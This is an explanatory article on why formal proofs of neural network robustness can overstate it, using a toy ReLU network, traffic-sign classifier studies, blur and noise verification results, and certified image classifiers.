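# Why proofs of neural network robustness can overstate it

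## What a robustness proof says and where it can overstate

A neural network that classifies images takes the brightness of every pixel, multiplies and adds these numbers through a series of layers, and produces one score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the multipliers, known as weights, until the answers are mostly right on a large set of examples. Engineers then test the network on images not used in training.

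A network that does well on such a test can still fail in an odd way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by altering it in a way that a person would hardly notice. They found the alteration by searching for the change that most increased the network's error, and the same alteration could fool a second network trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such inputs as small changes chosen to be the worst possible, and attributed the errors to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the total. The usual illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026),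 is a picture of a panda. The network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies an altered copy that looks identical to a person.

Researchers have broken many of the defences that others proposed. Part of the trouble is that a failed attack does little to show that a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A strong attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change the network's classification. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

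Formal verification uses a program called a verifier, which tries to prove that the network's answer stays right for every altered image in some set at once. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) stress that this means showing that no failing input can exist, which is much stronger than showing that nobody has found one.

Such a proof is useful, but even a correct one can make a network seem more robust than it is, because it holds only for one set of altered images and one mathematical description of the network. If an attacker or the weather can alter the image in a way that the set leaves out, the proof does not cover the result. If the program that runs the network computes something slightly different from the description, the proof may not apply to that program.

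### Local robustness and the margin

The property that verifiers most often try to prove is local robustness. Take one input x0 whose correct class is known. The margin at any input x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the answer is correct exactly when the margin is positive. Local robustness is then the statement

for all x with distance(x, x0) ≤ ε: margin(x) > 0.

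The inputs within distance ε of x0 form the perturbation set. This set and the condition on the output make up the specification, and a counterexample is any input in the set with a margin of zero or less. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines the property this way and describes it as the common setting for comparing verifiers. "Distance" there means the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows all the pixels to change at once by up to 0.1, each becoming brighter or darker independently of the others.

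A new image, unlike a test image, has no correct label attached, so a verifier can only measure the margin from the class the network chose. A proof then guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) emphasize this in *Position*. A certificate is the statement that one input's answer cannot change within a given set. It bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, so even an image that an attacker has already altered can receive one. The paper's extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always names the same class, which gives every input a certificate even though the classifier's accuracy is poor.

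A very small network is enough to show how verifiers work and how they go wrong. It has one input number x and two classes. Its only non-linear ingredient is the ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The correct class has a constant score c, and the other class has the score ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). The margin is therefore

m(x) = c − ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x).

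Let x0 = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, so that x can lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. The margin m peaks at c when x = 0, falling with slope 1 to the right and twice as fast to the left. With c = 1, the margin is 0.4 at the right end and 0.2 at the left end. The minimum is 0.2, which is positive, so the network is robust at x0.

This is visible without a verifier because the graph is small enough to draw by hand. A real image network has thousands of inputs and often many thousands of ReLUs, so it can't be checked by looking at a graph.

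### Sound, complete, and the price of being both

Verifiers differ in the guarantees they provide. A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Most verifiers can also answer "unknown".

Soundness and completeness do not imply each other. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but incomplete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program that only searches for counterexamples, and answers "proved" whenever it finds none, counts as complete because a true property has no counterexamples. Such a program is also unsound, and the example of the handwritten eight shows why that matters.

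Exact methods are, in theory, both sound and complete. They rely on the fact that a ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once each ReLU's mode is known, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its minimum. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

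In practice, a solver can skip most of the combinations. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for solving linear programs. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, corrects these errors one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the same ReLU repeatedly needs correcting. Reluplex could handle networks with 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, though one robustness proof took about four hours.

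Another exact method gives each ReLU a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. For the unit ReLU(x) in the small network, with output a, the constraints are a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ 0.6·δ and a ≤ x + 0.4·(1 − δ). Setting δ = 0 forces a = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces a = x. An off-the-shelf solver for mixed integer programs then searches over the switch settings. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used this method on a classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1. The solver found a counterexample for 4.38% of the samples and a certificate for all the others, which is about as conclusive as a robustness figure gets for that set of changes.

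### Bounds that err on the safe side

Larger networks need a method that takes less computation. Most fast verifiers replace the network with a simpler description, called a relaxation, that covers all its possible outputs and perhaps some impossible ones. If even the worst output in this larger set is acceptable, then so is every output the network can produce.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest version. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network, one layer at a time. If the input intervals to a layer have centre μ and radius r, then a layer with weights W and offsets b produces intervals with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. For a ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both limits. According to Gowal and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

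In the small network, x runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.6. −x runs from −0.6 to 0.4, so ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 0.4. With c = 1, the guaranteed lower limit on the margin is 1 − 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.4. The interval calculation therefore fails to prove that the margin is always positive, even though its true minimum is 0.2. The limit is too low because it combines the worst value of the first ReLU, which occurs at x = 0.6, with the worst value of the second, which occurs at x = −0.4, and no single x produces both.

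Linear relaxations keep track of that connection. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. If the input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output d satisfies

d ≥ 0, d ≥ z, and d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last of these is the chord, the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. For ReLU(x) it is 0.6x + 0.24. For ReLU(−x) it is 0.24 − 0.4x. Both ReLUs lower the margin, so putting the chords in their place gives a margin that is never too high:

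m(x) ≥ 1 − (0.6x + 0.24) − 2(0.24 − 0.4x) = 0.28 + 0.2x.

The line's smallest value on the interval is 0.2, at x = −0.4, which proves the property. The bound happens to be exact because the chords touch the ReLUs at both ends of the interval and the tent has its lowest point at one of those ends.

In deeper networks, the slack in one layer feeds into the next, and the triangles get wider. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that a large family of such relaxations could ever give. Even with those bounds, a wide gap remained between the share of inputs that the relaxations could certify and the share that survived a strong attack, so cleverer use of the same triangles would not close it.

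*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that when a relaxation fails, the "counterexample" behind the failure may be spurious, an output of the relaxation that the real network never produces. To address this, branch and bound splits the problem, often by fixing the mode of one ReLU, and bounds each half separately. Within each half, the fixed ReLU is linear and contributes no error of its own, according to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). The verifier discards any piece whose lower bound is positive and keeps splitting the rest.

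In the small network, one cut at x = 0 is enough. To the left, ReLU(x) is zero, and even crude intervals give a margin of at least 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. To the right, ReLU(−x) is zero, and the same intervals give at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The margin is positive on both halves, which completes the proof. According to the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound in this way.

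A loose bound can make a network look less robust than it is. Gowal and colleagues measured the same networks twice, once with intervals alone and once with a solver that needs far more computation. For their network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, intervals certified 44.12% of the test images against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and the solver certified 50.02%. Even the second figure may be too low, because the researchers counted an image as vulnerable whenever the solver ran out of time.

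*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) adds that the shortfall depends on how the network was trained. Networks trained against attacks often do well under complete verifiers, but common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs. A low certified figure can therefore mean a fragile network or a weak verifier, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which. A weak verifier's error is harmless to anyone who relies on the figure, though, because it understates the network's robustness.

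### Shortcuts that err on the hopeful side

Lowering the constant score from 1 to 0.7 shifts the whole tent down by 0.3. At x = −0.4 the margin is now 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the network is no longer robust. Every x from −0.4 to −0.35 is a counterexample.

The sound methods correctly give no proof of robustness here, since the lower bound on the margin is −0.7 with intervals and −0.1 with the chords. Other simplifications can wrongly suggest that the network is robust. One is to replace the network with a stand-in model, such as the straight line 0.7 − x, which equals the margin around x0 = 0.1. The line's minimum over the whole interval is +0.1, at x = 0.6, which would make the network robust. But nothing guarantees that the line bounds the network's margin further from x0. At x = −0.4 it gives a margin of 1.1, while the true margin is −0.1.

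Checking only the inputs from 0 to 0.6 is another way to make the same mistake. The minimum over that range is 0.1, so every input in it is fine, but the counterexamples lie outside it.

| Method | Lowest margin, c = 1 | Lowest margin, c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum on [−0.4, 0.6] | 0.2, robust | −0.1, not robust |
| Interval bounds | −0.4, no proof | −0.7, no proof |
| Chord relaxation | 0.2, proved | −0.1, no proof |
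| Straight line through x0 | 0.4, "robust" | 0.1, wrongly "robust" |
| Only x from 0 to 0.6 | 0.4, "robust" | 0.1, wrongly "robust" |

An attack that follows the slope leads to the same error. At x0 the margin falls towards the right, so the attack moves right, stops at 0.6 with a margin of 0.1 and finds no counterexample. Testing a grid of points is no safer, because the margin is positive at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

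These examples simplify methods that people have used. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) estimated how far each image was from its nearest counterexample. Finding the exact distance was too slow, so they searched only the region around the image in which every ReLU keeps its mode and the network is linear. They wrote, "In some sense, convex restriction is the opposite of convex relaxation." A relaxation includes behaviour that the network can't produce, whereas their restriction leaves out behaviour that it can produce, so their estimated distance can never be smaller than the true one. In the small network with c = 0.7, the restricted search looks only at x ≥ 0 and finds the nearest change of answer at x = 0.7, a distance of 0.6. The true nearest change is at x = −0.35, a distance of 0.45. With ε = 0.5, the restricted search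 would therefore wrongly indicate that the network is robust at this input.

Bastani and colleagues presented their result as an estimate, not a proof, and their method improved on earlier ones. They tested one digit classifier with changes of up to 20 brightness steps out of 255. A quick attack based on the sign of the slope found a counterexample for only one of 10,000 test images, which on its own would have suggested that the network was almost invulnerable. An older, more careful attack found counterexamples for 1.32% of the images. Their restricted search found them for 7.15%, so the true share is at least that high.

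Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that fixing each ReLU in one mode makes the verification problem tractable, but verifies only an approximation of the desired property. They similarly objected to a method that replaced the continuous perturbation set with finitely many points, since irregularities between those points could go undetected.

### Smaller sets and higher figures

Leaving part of the perturbation set unchecked and choosing a small set in the first place have the same effect on the reported number. Suppose S and T are two perturbation sets around each test input, with S inside T. If the margin is positive everywhere on T, it is positive everywhere on S. Every input that is robust on T is therefore robust on S, and so

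share of inputs robust on T ≤ share of inputs robust on S.

For one input to an aircraft network that Katz and colleagues examined, Reluplex proved that the network's advice could not change within a distance of 0.025, but found a counterexample within 0.05. Both results are correct, but someone who needed robustness at the larger distance and heard only the first result would have been misled.

Published results usually give certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies on S. A sound verifier certifies only what is true, so

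certified accuracy on S ≤ share of inputs robust on S.

The certified accuracy on S and the true robustness on T both lie below the true robustness on S, but these inequalities don't determine which of the first two is higher.

In the small network, a sound verifier that checks S can report a figure below or above the true figure for T. Suppose a test set has two inputs, one with the margin curve for c = 1 and the other with the curve for c = 0.7. Let T be the full interval from −0.4 to 0.6 and let S be slightly shorter, from −0.3 to 0.6. Only the first input is robust on T, so the true figure is 50%, but both are robust on S. A verifier that uses intervals on S gets lower bounds of −0.2 and −0.5, so it certifies neither input and reports 0%. A verifier that uses chords gets 0.4 and 0.1, so it certifies both and reports 100%.

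So a better verifier does not solve the problem. Tighter bounds raise the certified figure towards the true figure for S, and if S is too small, the certified figure can then exceed the true figure for T. The computationally intensive solver certified six more points on CIFAR-10, which improves our knowledge of changes of up to 2/255 but is no evidence that real changes stay within that limit.

The same inequality is also the best argument for proving robustness on small sets. If a network fails on S, it fails on every T that contains S. Along these lines, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that robustness to changes of bounded size (ℓp denotes a family of distance measures) is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and that certificates end the back-and-forth between attacks and defences. Both claims are reasonable within the set, but many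 unsafe systems may also meet a minimal requirement.

### From the threat model to the running program

A proof can fail to match the real world for reasons other than the choice of set. It should start from a threat model, which states what an attacker or the environment can change, know and aim at. Several steps connect the threat model to a program running on real hardware, and each can go wrong in a different way.

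- The threat model can omit changes that do occur, such as the rotations and shifts of an image that, as Cullen and colleagues note, distance-based certificates are unlikely to cover.
- The specification can be narrower than the threat model, for instance by allowing a change of 0.025 where an attacker can manage 0.05.
- The mathematical network can be a stand-in for the real one, like the straight line through x0, or a single component of a system whose other parts nobody analysed.
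- The verifier can use a method that is unsound, or one with a built-in chance of error, as in randomised smoothing, where a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input yields the certificate.
- The verifier's code can contain a mistake even when the method is sound, like the since-corrected bug in a popular tool that led it to report false proofs in the tests of *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026).
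- The deployed network can round its numbers and order its additions differently from the exact arithmetic in the proof, and Szász and colleagues proved that soundness for the exact network does not guarantee soundness for the deployed one.

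## Traffic sign recognition: the changes that are proved and the changes that occur

A car's camera captures road signs at an angle, in shadow, behind branches and sometimes with stickers on them. A threat model for a sign classifier has to include all of these conditions. Most proofs about image classifiers cover only small changes to pixels, where each pixel varies independently of the others.

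Germany's Federal Office for Information Security worked with the Zurich company LatticeFlow to measure how much the choice of changes matters. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, trained two classifiers on a standard collection of German sign photographs, with 43 classes of sign, 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. The "pre-trained" classifier, which had already learned from a large general collection of photographs, took images of 299 × 299 pixels and classified 99.0% of the test images correctly. The "self-trained" classifier, a smaller network of similar design that learned only from the signs, took images of 32 × 32 pixels and classified 97.4% correctly.

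For each kind of change, the researchers searched for an altered version of each test image that the network misclassified. Their robustness score is the share of correctly classified images for which they found no such version. Because this was a test rather than a proof, each score is an upper limit on the true share of robust images, which makes the low scores the most informative.

| Change to the image | Self-trained | Pre-trained |
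|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, uniform | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| Every pixel, by a small amount | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| Brightness, uneven | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

The pre-trained network scored 99.5% on rotation and 2.1% on small changes to every pixel. Training probably explains part of the gap, because the researchers randomly rotated the training images by up to 15 degrees and varied their colours, but did not train either network against worst-case pixel changes. Resolution may matter too. The pre-trained network takes in about 268,000 numbers per image and the self-trained one about 3,000, so tiny changes to the pre-trained network's input can add up across far more numbers.

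Which of the two networks does better also depends on the type of change. Someone who looked only at small changes to every pixel would choose the self-trained network, even though it does worse on rotation, scaling, noise and both kinds of brightness change.

Uneven brightness can lighten some parts of the picture while darkening others, as when a branch casts a shadow across a sign. It includes uniform brightness as a special case, so a certified figure above 56.1% for the pre-trained network under uniform brightness would overstate its robustness to uneven brightness. The test does not rule out such a figure, because the search under uniform brightness found no errors on 96.6% of the images.

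A sticker changes a patch of pixels by a large amount, so it lies outside any set of small changes. The researchers found a damaging sticker for 72.8% of the images that the pre-trained network had classified correctly. How alarming this is depends on how large the sticker may be, since a person couldn't read a speed limit sign either if a sticker hid the number.

Berghoff and colleagues trained both networks with very limited resources and expected car makers' models to do better on average. They also looked mainly at naturally occurring changes, and expected specialised attacks to lower the scores further.

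### Two changes at once

A sign can be off-centre and far away at the same time. In the researchers' test of combined changes, the score was 94.7% for translation (shifting the sign within the picture) and 93.0% for scaling, but 85.5% when both could happen together.

Some fall is inevitable, because the combined set includes every pure shift and every pure change of scale. But at most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of the images failed under either one alone, and 14.5% failed under the combination. So at least 2.2% of the images failed only when the two could occur together. Rotation and blur showed less sign of interacting. Their separate scores were 96.1% and 96.9%, and the combined score was 93.5%. The separate failures, which add up to 3.9% + 3.1% = 7.0%, could account for all of the 6.5% that failed under the combination.

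Replacing the searches with proofs would not have helped. Suppose that a is the amount of shift and b the amount of rescaling, each between 0 and 1, and that the margin for some image is

m(a, b) = 1 − 0.6a − 0.6b.

With b = 0 the margin never falls below 0.4, so a verifier can prove robustness to shifts. With a = 0 the same holds for rescaling. At a = b = 1, however, the margin is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. Both proofs are correct, but the one about shifts applies only to the original image, not to one that has been rescaled. Covering the combination this way would take a separate proof about shifts for each of infinitely many scales, so the verifier has to treat a and b together.

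Berghoff and colleagues tested changes only in pairs, and called this a first step, since real conditions mix all of them at different strengths.

### How specifications become narrow

The same researchers warned that formal verification could create "a false sense of security", because verifiers could handle only a few kinds of change, mostly to individual pixels. Five years later, the traffic sign benchmark in the annual verification competition, which uses the same German photographs, is still limited to pixel changes. Ladner and colleagues report that its proposers gave occluded signs as one reason for concern, and listed perspective, shade, faded colours and lighting among the difficulties in the data. But their 45 specifications allow only independent pixel changes, at five sizes from 1 to 15 brightness steps, for three images per network. The specifications also do not cover signs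 from other countries. One of the networks classified 96.45% of the German test images correctly, but 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the proposers had removed classes of sign that the German collection lacks.

Part of the reason is the language in which people write specifications. VNN-LIB, the standard one, describes a property by constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Limiting a pixel's brightness takes two inequalities. Rotating an image by an angle θ moves the point (u, v) to

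(u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ),

and the brightness at the new position is a blend of neighbouring pixels. VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine, so nobody can write this down in it directly. Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input and one output, which rules out, for example, a direct comparison of two networks.

Benchmark designers worked around these limits by building the missing mathematics into the network. For a power-grid benchmark, they added layers that compute sines and cosines. For an aircraft taxiing benchmark, where the required output depended on the input, they copied the inputs through to the output. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to the related practice of merging several networks into one file before verification, because the system runs the separate files in deployment.

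Version 2.0 lets one specification cover several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. The specification can also refer to values in hidden layers and state which type of number a network uses. In principle, one network could produce altered images and a second could classify them, with a constraint linking the first network's output to the second's input, so the two would not need to be merged.

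Ladner and colleagues write that the new version handles nonlinear operations. Roy and colleagues list only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and state that these are the same operations as in version 1.0. Both statements can be true, because multiplying two variables is nonlinear, but a rotation would still need its own network. The traffic sign benchmark came in both versions in 2026, so its properties still had to fit the older one.

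A richer property may also take too long to prove. In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026), Hai Duong and three colleagues tested networks that recognise spoken commands, using recordings warped so that parts ran faster or slower. With the mildest warping, the verifier proved 281 of 360 cases. With three times as much, it proved 19. It found no counterexample at either strength and ran out of time on the other cases. The layers that compute the warping had increased the size of the problem from about 41,000 neurons (the network's basic units) to 48 million. Results like these give people who write specifications a strong reason to choose small perturbation sets.

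The need to compare verifiers also shapes competition benchmarks. The organisers allow about six hours for most benchmarks, and two image benchmarks in 2026 came from the 2022 competition. For a benchmark of vision transformers (a newer type of image network), the proposers removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample and images whose robustness a simple verifier could prove. The power-grid team set the size of the changes by checking whether a standard attack could easily succeed. These are sensible ways to find problems of the right difficulty, but they have little to do with how much an input varies in use.

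More generally, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), researchers have mostly worked on properties that a simple formula can express, and the gap between these properties and the changes that occur in deployment remains an open problem.

### Proving blur, haze and contrast

Some realistic changes are easier to handle than their effect on the pixels suggests, because a single number can describe their strength. Paterson, Wu and colleagues verified classifiers of German traffic signs against blur, haze and changes in contrast in *DeepCert* (2021). They point out that such changes are usually not small pixel by pixel, so limits on pixel distance miss them.

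Take three neighbouring pixels with brightness 0, 0.9 and 0, and blur them horizontally with a strength z between 0 and 1. Each pixel keeps a fraction 1 − 2z/3 of its brightness, and z/3 goes to the neighbour on each side. The three pixels become

0.3z, 0.9 − 0.6z, 0.3z.

At full strength, all three pixels equal 0.3. The middle pixel has changed by 0.6, six times the limit of 0.1 in a typical digit-recognition proof.

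Limits wide enough to include the blur also include images that no strength of this blur can produce. The outer pixels would range from 0 to 0.3 and the middle one from 0.3 to 0.9, each independently, which allows the images (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) and (0, 0.3, 0). A network that misclassifies either of these can't be proved robust within these limits, even if it classifies every blurred image correctly.

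Duong and colleagues measured how much this costs. They took 1,620 cases in which an image classifier had to withstand motion blur at one of three angles. With a box around the blurred images, the verifier proved none of them. They then made the strength z the only input. If x is the original image and Bx the fully blurred one, the altered image is

x(z) = x + z(Bx − x),

which is linear in z, so one extra layer in front of the network can compute it. The verifier now had to check a single interval of z, and it proved 1,099 cases.

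The result depended heavily on how much blur the specification allowed.

| Blur allowed, as a share of full strength | Proved | Counterexample found | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| Up to 100% | 202 | 294 | 44 |

Each row has 540 cases. At full strength, these networks withstand motion blur in 37% of cases, and the figure could be no higher than 46% even if every unfinished case turned out to be robust. Someone who saw only the top row would think the figure was 97%.

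The abstract of *Verifying Structural Robustness* gives a success rate of 78% over all 5,508 problems, including sound recordings and heart traces, but this counts both proofs of robustness and counterexamples as successes. The verifier proved robustness in 3,529 problems, or 64% of the total, and found counterexamples in another 760.

Using a single variable has its own cost. All the numbers that describe the blur must rise and fall together, so the specification covers one pattern of blur at different strengths. A slightly lopsided blur is outside it, as the researchers acknowledge. So is any blur that comes with another change. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) has the same gap in another setting. It examines noise, brightness and contrast one at a time and finds the classifier most sensitive to noise, but that leaves open what happens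 on a dim day with a noisy camera.

### Blur and noise together

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, tried to close both gaps. They let each number in the blur pattern vary within its own limits, instead of scaling one fixed pattern, and then added independent noise of up to 0.04 to each pixel. The verifier searches over the pattern and the noise at once, so its proof covers their combinations.

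The tests covered 300 cases of horizontal motion blur on five image networks of various sizes. The competition's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, produced the following results.

| What may change | Proved | Counterexample found | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of one fixed blur | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Each number in the blur pattern | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| The pattern, with noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
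| The pattern, with noise on every pixel | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The proved share falls from 56.3% to 16.7%. The counterexamples show that this drop comes mainly from real failures, though some of it could come from the verifier being unable to settle harder problems. With noise on every pixel, only the 50 proved cases and the 44 undecided ones can be robust, 94 in total. At least 75 of the 169 cases proved for the fixed blur must therefore fail when the pattern is free and noise is present.

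The 16.7% figure is not a reliable measure of the networks' robustness to real blur and noise. An ordinary blur spreads light around without adding any, so the numbers in its pattern sum to one. When each number varies freely, the sum can be higher or lower, and the perturbation set then includes images brighter or darker than any blur would make them. *Verifying Structural Robustness*, by the same group, points out that extra variables can produce spurious solutions for this reason. The dual-perturbation study found that its counterexamples closely resembled the originals, which is some reassurance, but an image can look like the original without being one that a shaking camera would record. Some of the 206 counterexamples may be of this kind, in which case the study understates the networks' robustness to real blur.

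The free pattern may also leave out some changes. Duong and colleagues prove that their family of patterns contains every mixture of fixed blurs, but only if the limits on each number in the pattern are wide enough, and whoever writes the specification chooses those limits. Rotation, stickers and uneven brightness are not covered, however wide the limits are.

### Moving the camera

Blur and noise can be applied to an existing picture, but the effect of moving the camera depends on the shape of the scene, because near objects shift more than distant ones and some surfaces disappear behind others. The MetaRoom benchmark therefore uses detailed three-dimensional scans of indoor objects to calculate what a camera would see from nearby positions. The network must choose the same label, out of 20 objects, for all of these views.

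The movements are extremely small. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.00001 metres along one axis and 0.00025 degrees of rotation about another. The distance is a hundredth of a millimetre, less than the width of a human hair. A proof that covers it in both directions spans 0.02 millimetres, so covering one centimetre along that axis would take 500 proofs, each with its own starting image. None would cover the camera also turning or moving sideways.

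The competition version also replaces the projected images with a box that spans the lowest to the highest value of each pixel over the movement. Like the box around a blur, it contains images that no camera position produces, so MetaRoom is stricter than necessary within its range of movement. That range is far smaller than any movement a robot would make. A MetaRoom certificate is evidence that verification can start from the geometry of a scene, but it does little to show that the classifier would work on a moving robot.

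### Letting a network generate the changes

Fog, dirt and wear have no convenient formula. One response is to train a second network, a generative model, to produce the altered images. It takes the original image x and a short list of numbers w that controls the alteration, and outputs a new image G(x, w). The specification then requires

for all w in W: the classifier gives the right answer on G(x, w),

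where W is a small region of control values. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one long network.

A competition benchmark from the Marabou verifier team does this for handwritten digits. Its generator produces sheared digits, slanted like italics, and W is a ball around the control values for a typical shear. In the aircraft taxiing benchmark, a generator supplies runway pictures to a steering network. Two of the generator's inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading, and two more, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent all changes in the environment.

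This makes the perturbation set much richer, but the proof covers only what the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a certain kind of shadow, the classifier can fail on that shadow and still receive a certificate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network used in the specification. Two numbers are also very few to describe all the ways weather and light can change how a runway looks. The generator can also produce images that never occur, and so cause failures that don't matter.

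In theory, a proof can allow for the mismatch. Suppose every real altered image differs from some generated image by at most η in each pixel. A proof that covers every generated image with independent changes of up to η added to each pixel would then cover the real images too. This is the dual-perturbation idea with a generator in place of the blur.

η can be hard to find. For shear, a formula gives the correct slanted image, which one can compare with the generator's output. For fog, there are only photographs to compare with, and an η large enough for all of them may be too small for other foggy scenes.

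## Certified image classifiers: changes that leave the certified region

Certified training prepares a network for verification. During training, developers compute bounds on the network's outputs over each perturbation set, often with intervals, and adjust the weights to improve both the bounds and the ordinary predictions. Networks trained this way reach the highest certified accuracies, so they best show what verifiers can now prove about images.

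Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks from 2026. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs and TinyImageNet has 200. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images and ε | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
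| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

For the normal network at 8/255, the certified figure is nearly exact. Even if every undecided image were robust, the true share of robust images would be only 35.49% + 1.34% = 36.83%. The uncertainty is larger at 2/255, where the wide network's true share could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. Its lower certified accuracy is therefore no evidence that it is less robust than the normal network.

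These values of ε are small. An image file usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 1/255, each number can change by 1, the smallest change the file can record. With ε = 8/255, each number can change by up to 8, about 3% of the range, which looks like faint grain at most in a photograph. Darkening a picture by a tenth lowers a value of 200 to 180, and this change of 20 is far outside the set.

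The normal network provably withstands faint grain on about a third of the CIFAR-10 images, but it misclassifies 42.81% of the full set even when the images are unaltered. The network of the same design trained for 2/255 misclassifies only 16.46%, which shows roughly how much training for the larger ε reduces ordinary accuracy.

### Wrong answers with strong certificates

An image that an attacker has already altered can still receive a certificate, because the certificate covers images close to the altered one, and the original may not be among them.

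The small network from the start shows how this can happen. With c = 0.7 its margin is

m(x) = 0.7 − ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x).

At the original input, x = 0.1, the answer is correct and the largest possible certified radius is 0.45, the distance to the nearest point where the answer changes. Suppose an attacker moves the input to 1.2. The margin there is −0.5 and the answer is wrong, but the nearest such point is 0.7, a distance of 0.5. The altered input therefore qualifies for a larger certified radius than the original. The certificate is correct, since every input between 0.7 and 1.7 gets the same wrong answer.

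To turn a correctly classified image into one that gets a wrong answer with certified radius r, an attacker must change it by more than r. With a smaller change, the original would lie within the altered image's certified radius, so both would get the same answer. How much protection this gives depends on whether people would notice a change larger than r.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for changes to images that are large in distance but look natural. One defence they tested was randomised smoothing, which certifies a radius in Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values). They compared the average certified radii of unaltered images with those of altered images that the classifier got wrong.

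| Images | Noise level | Unaltered | Altered, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

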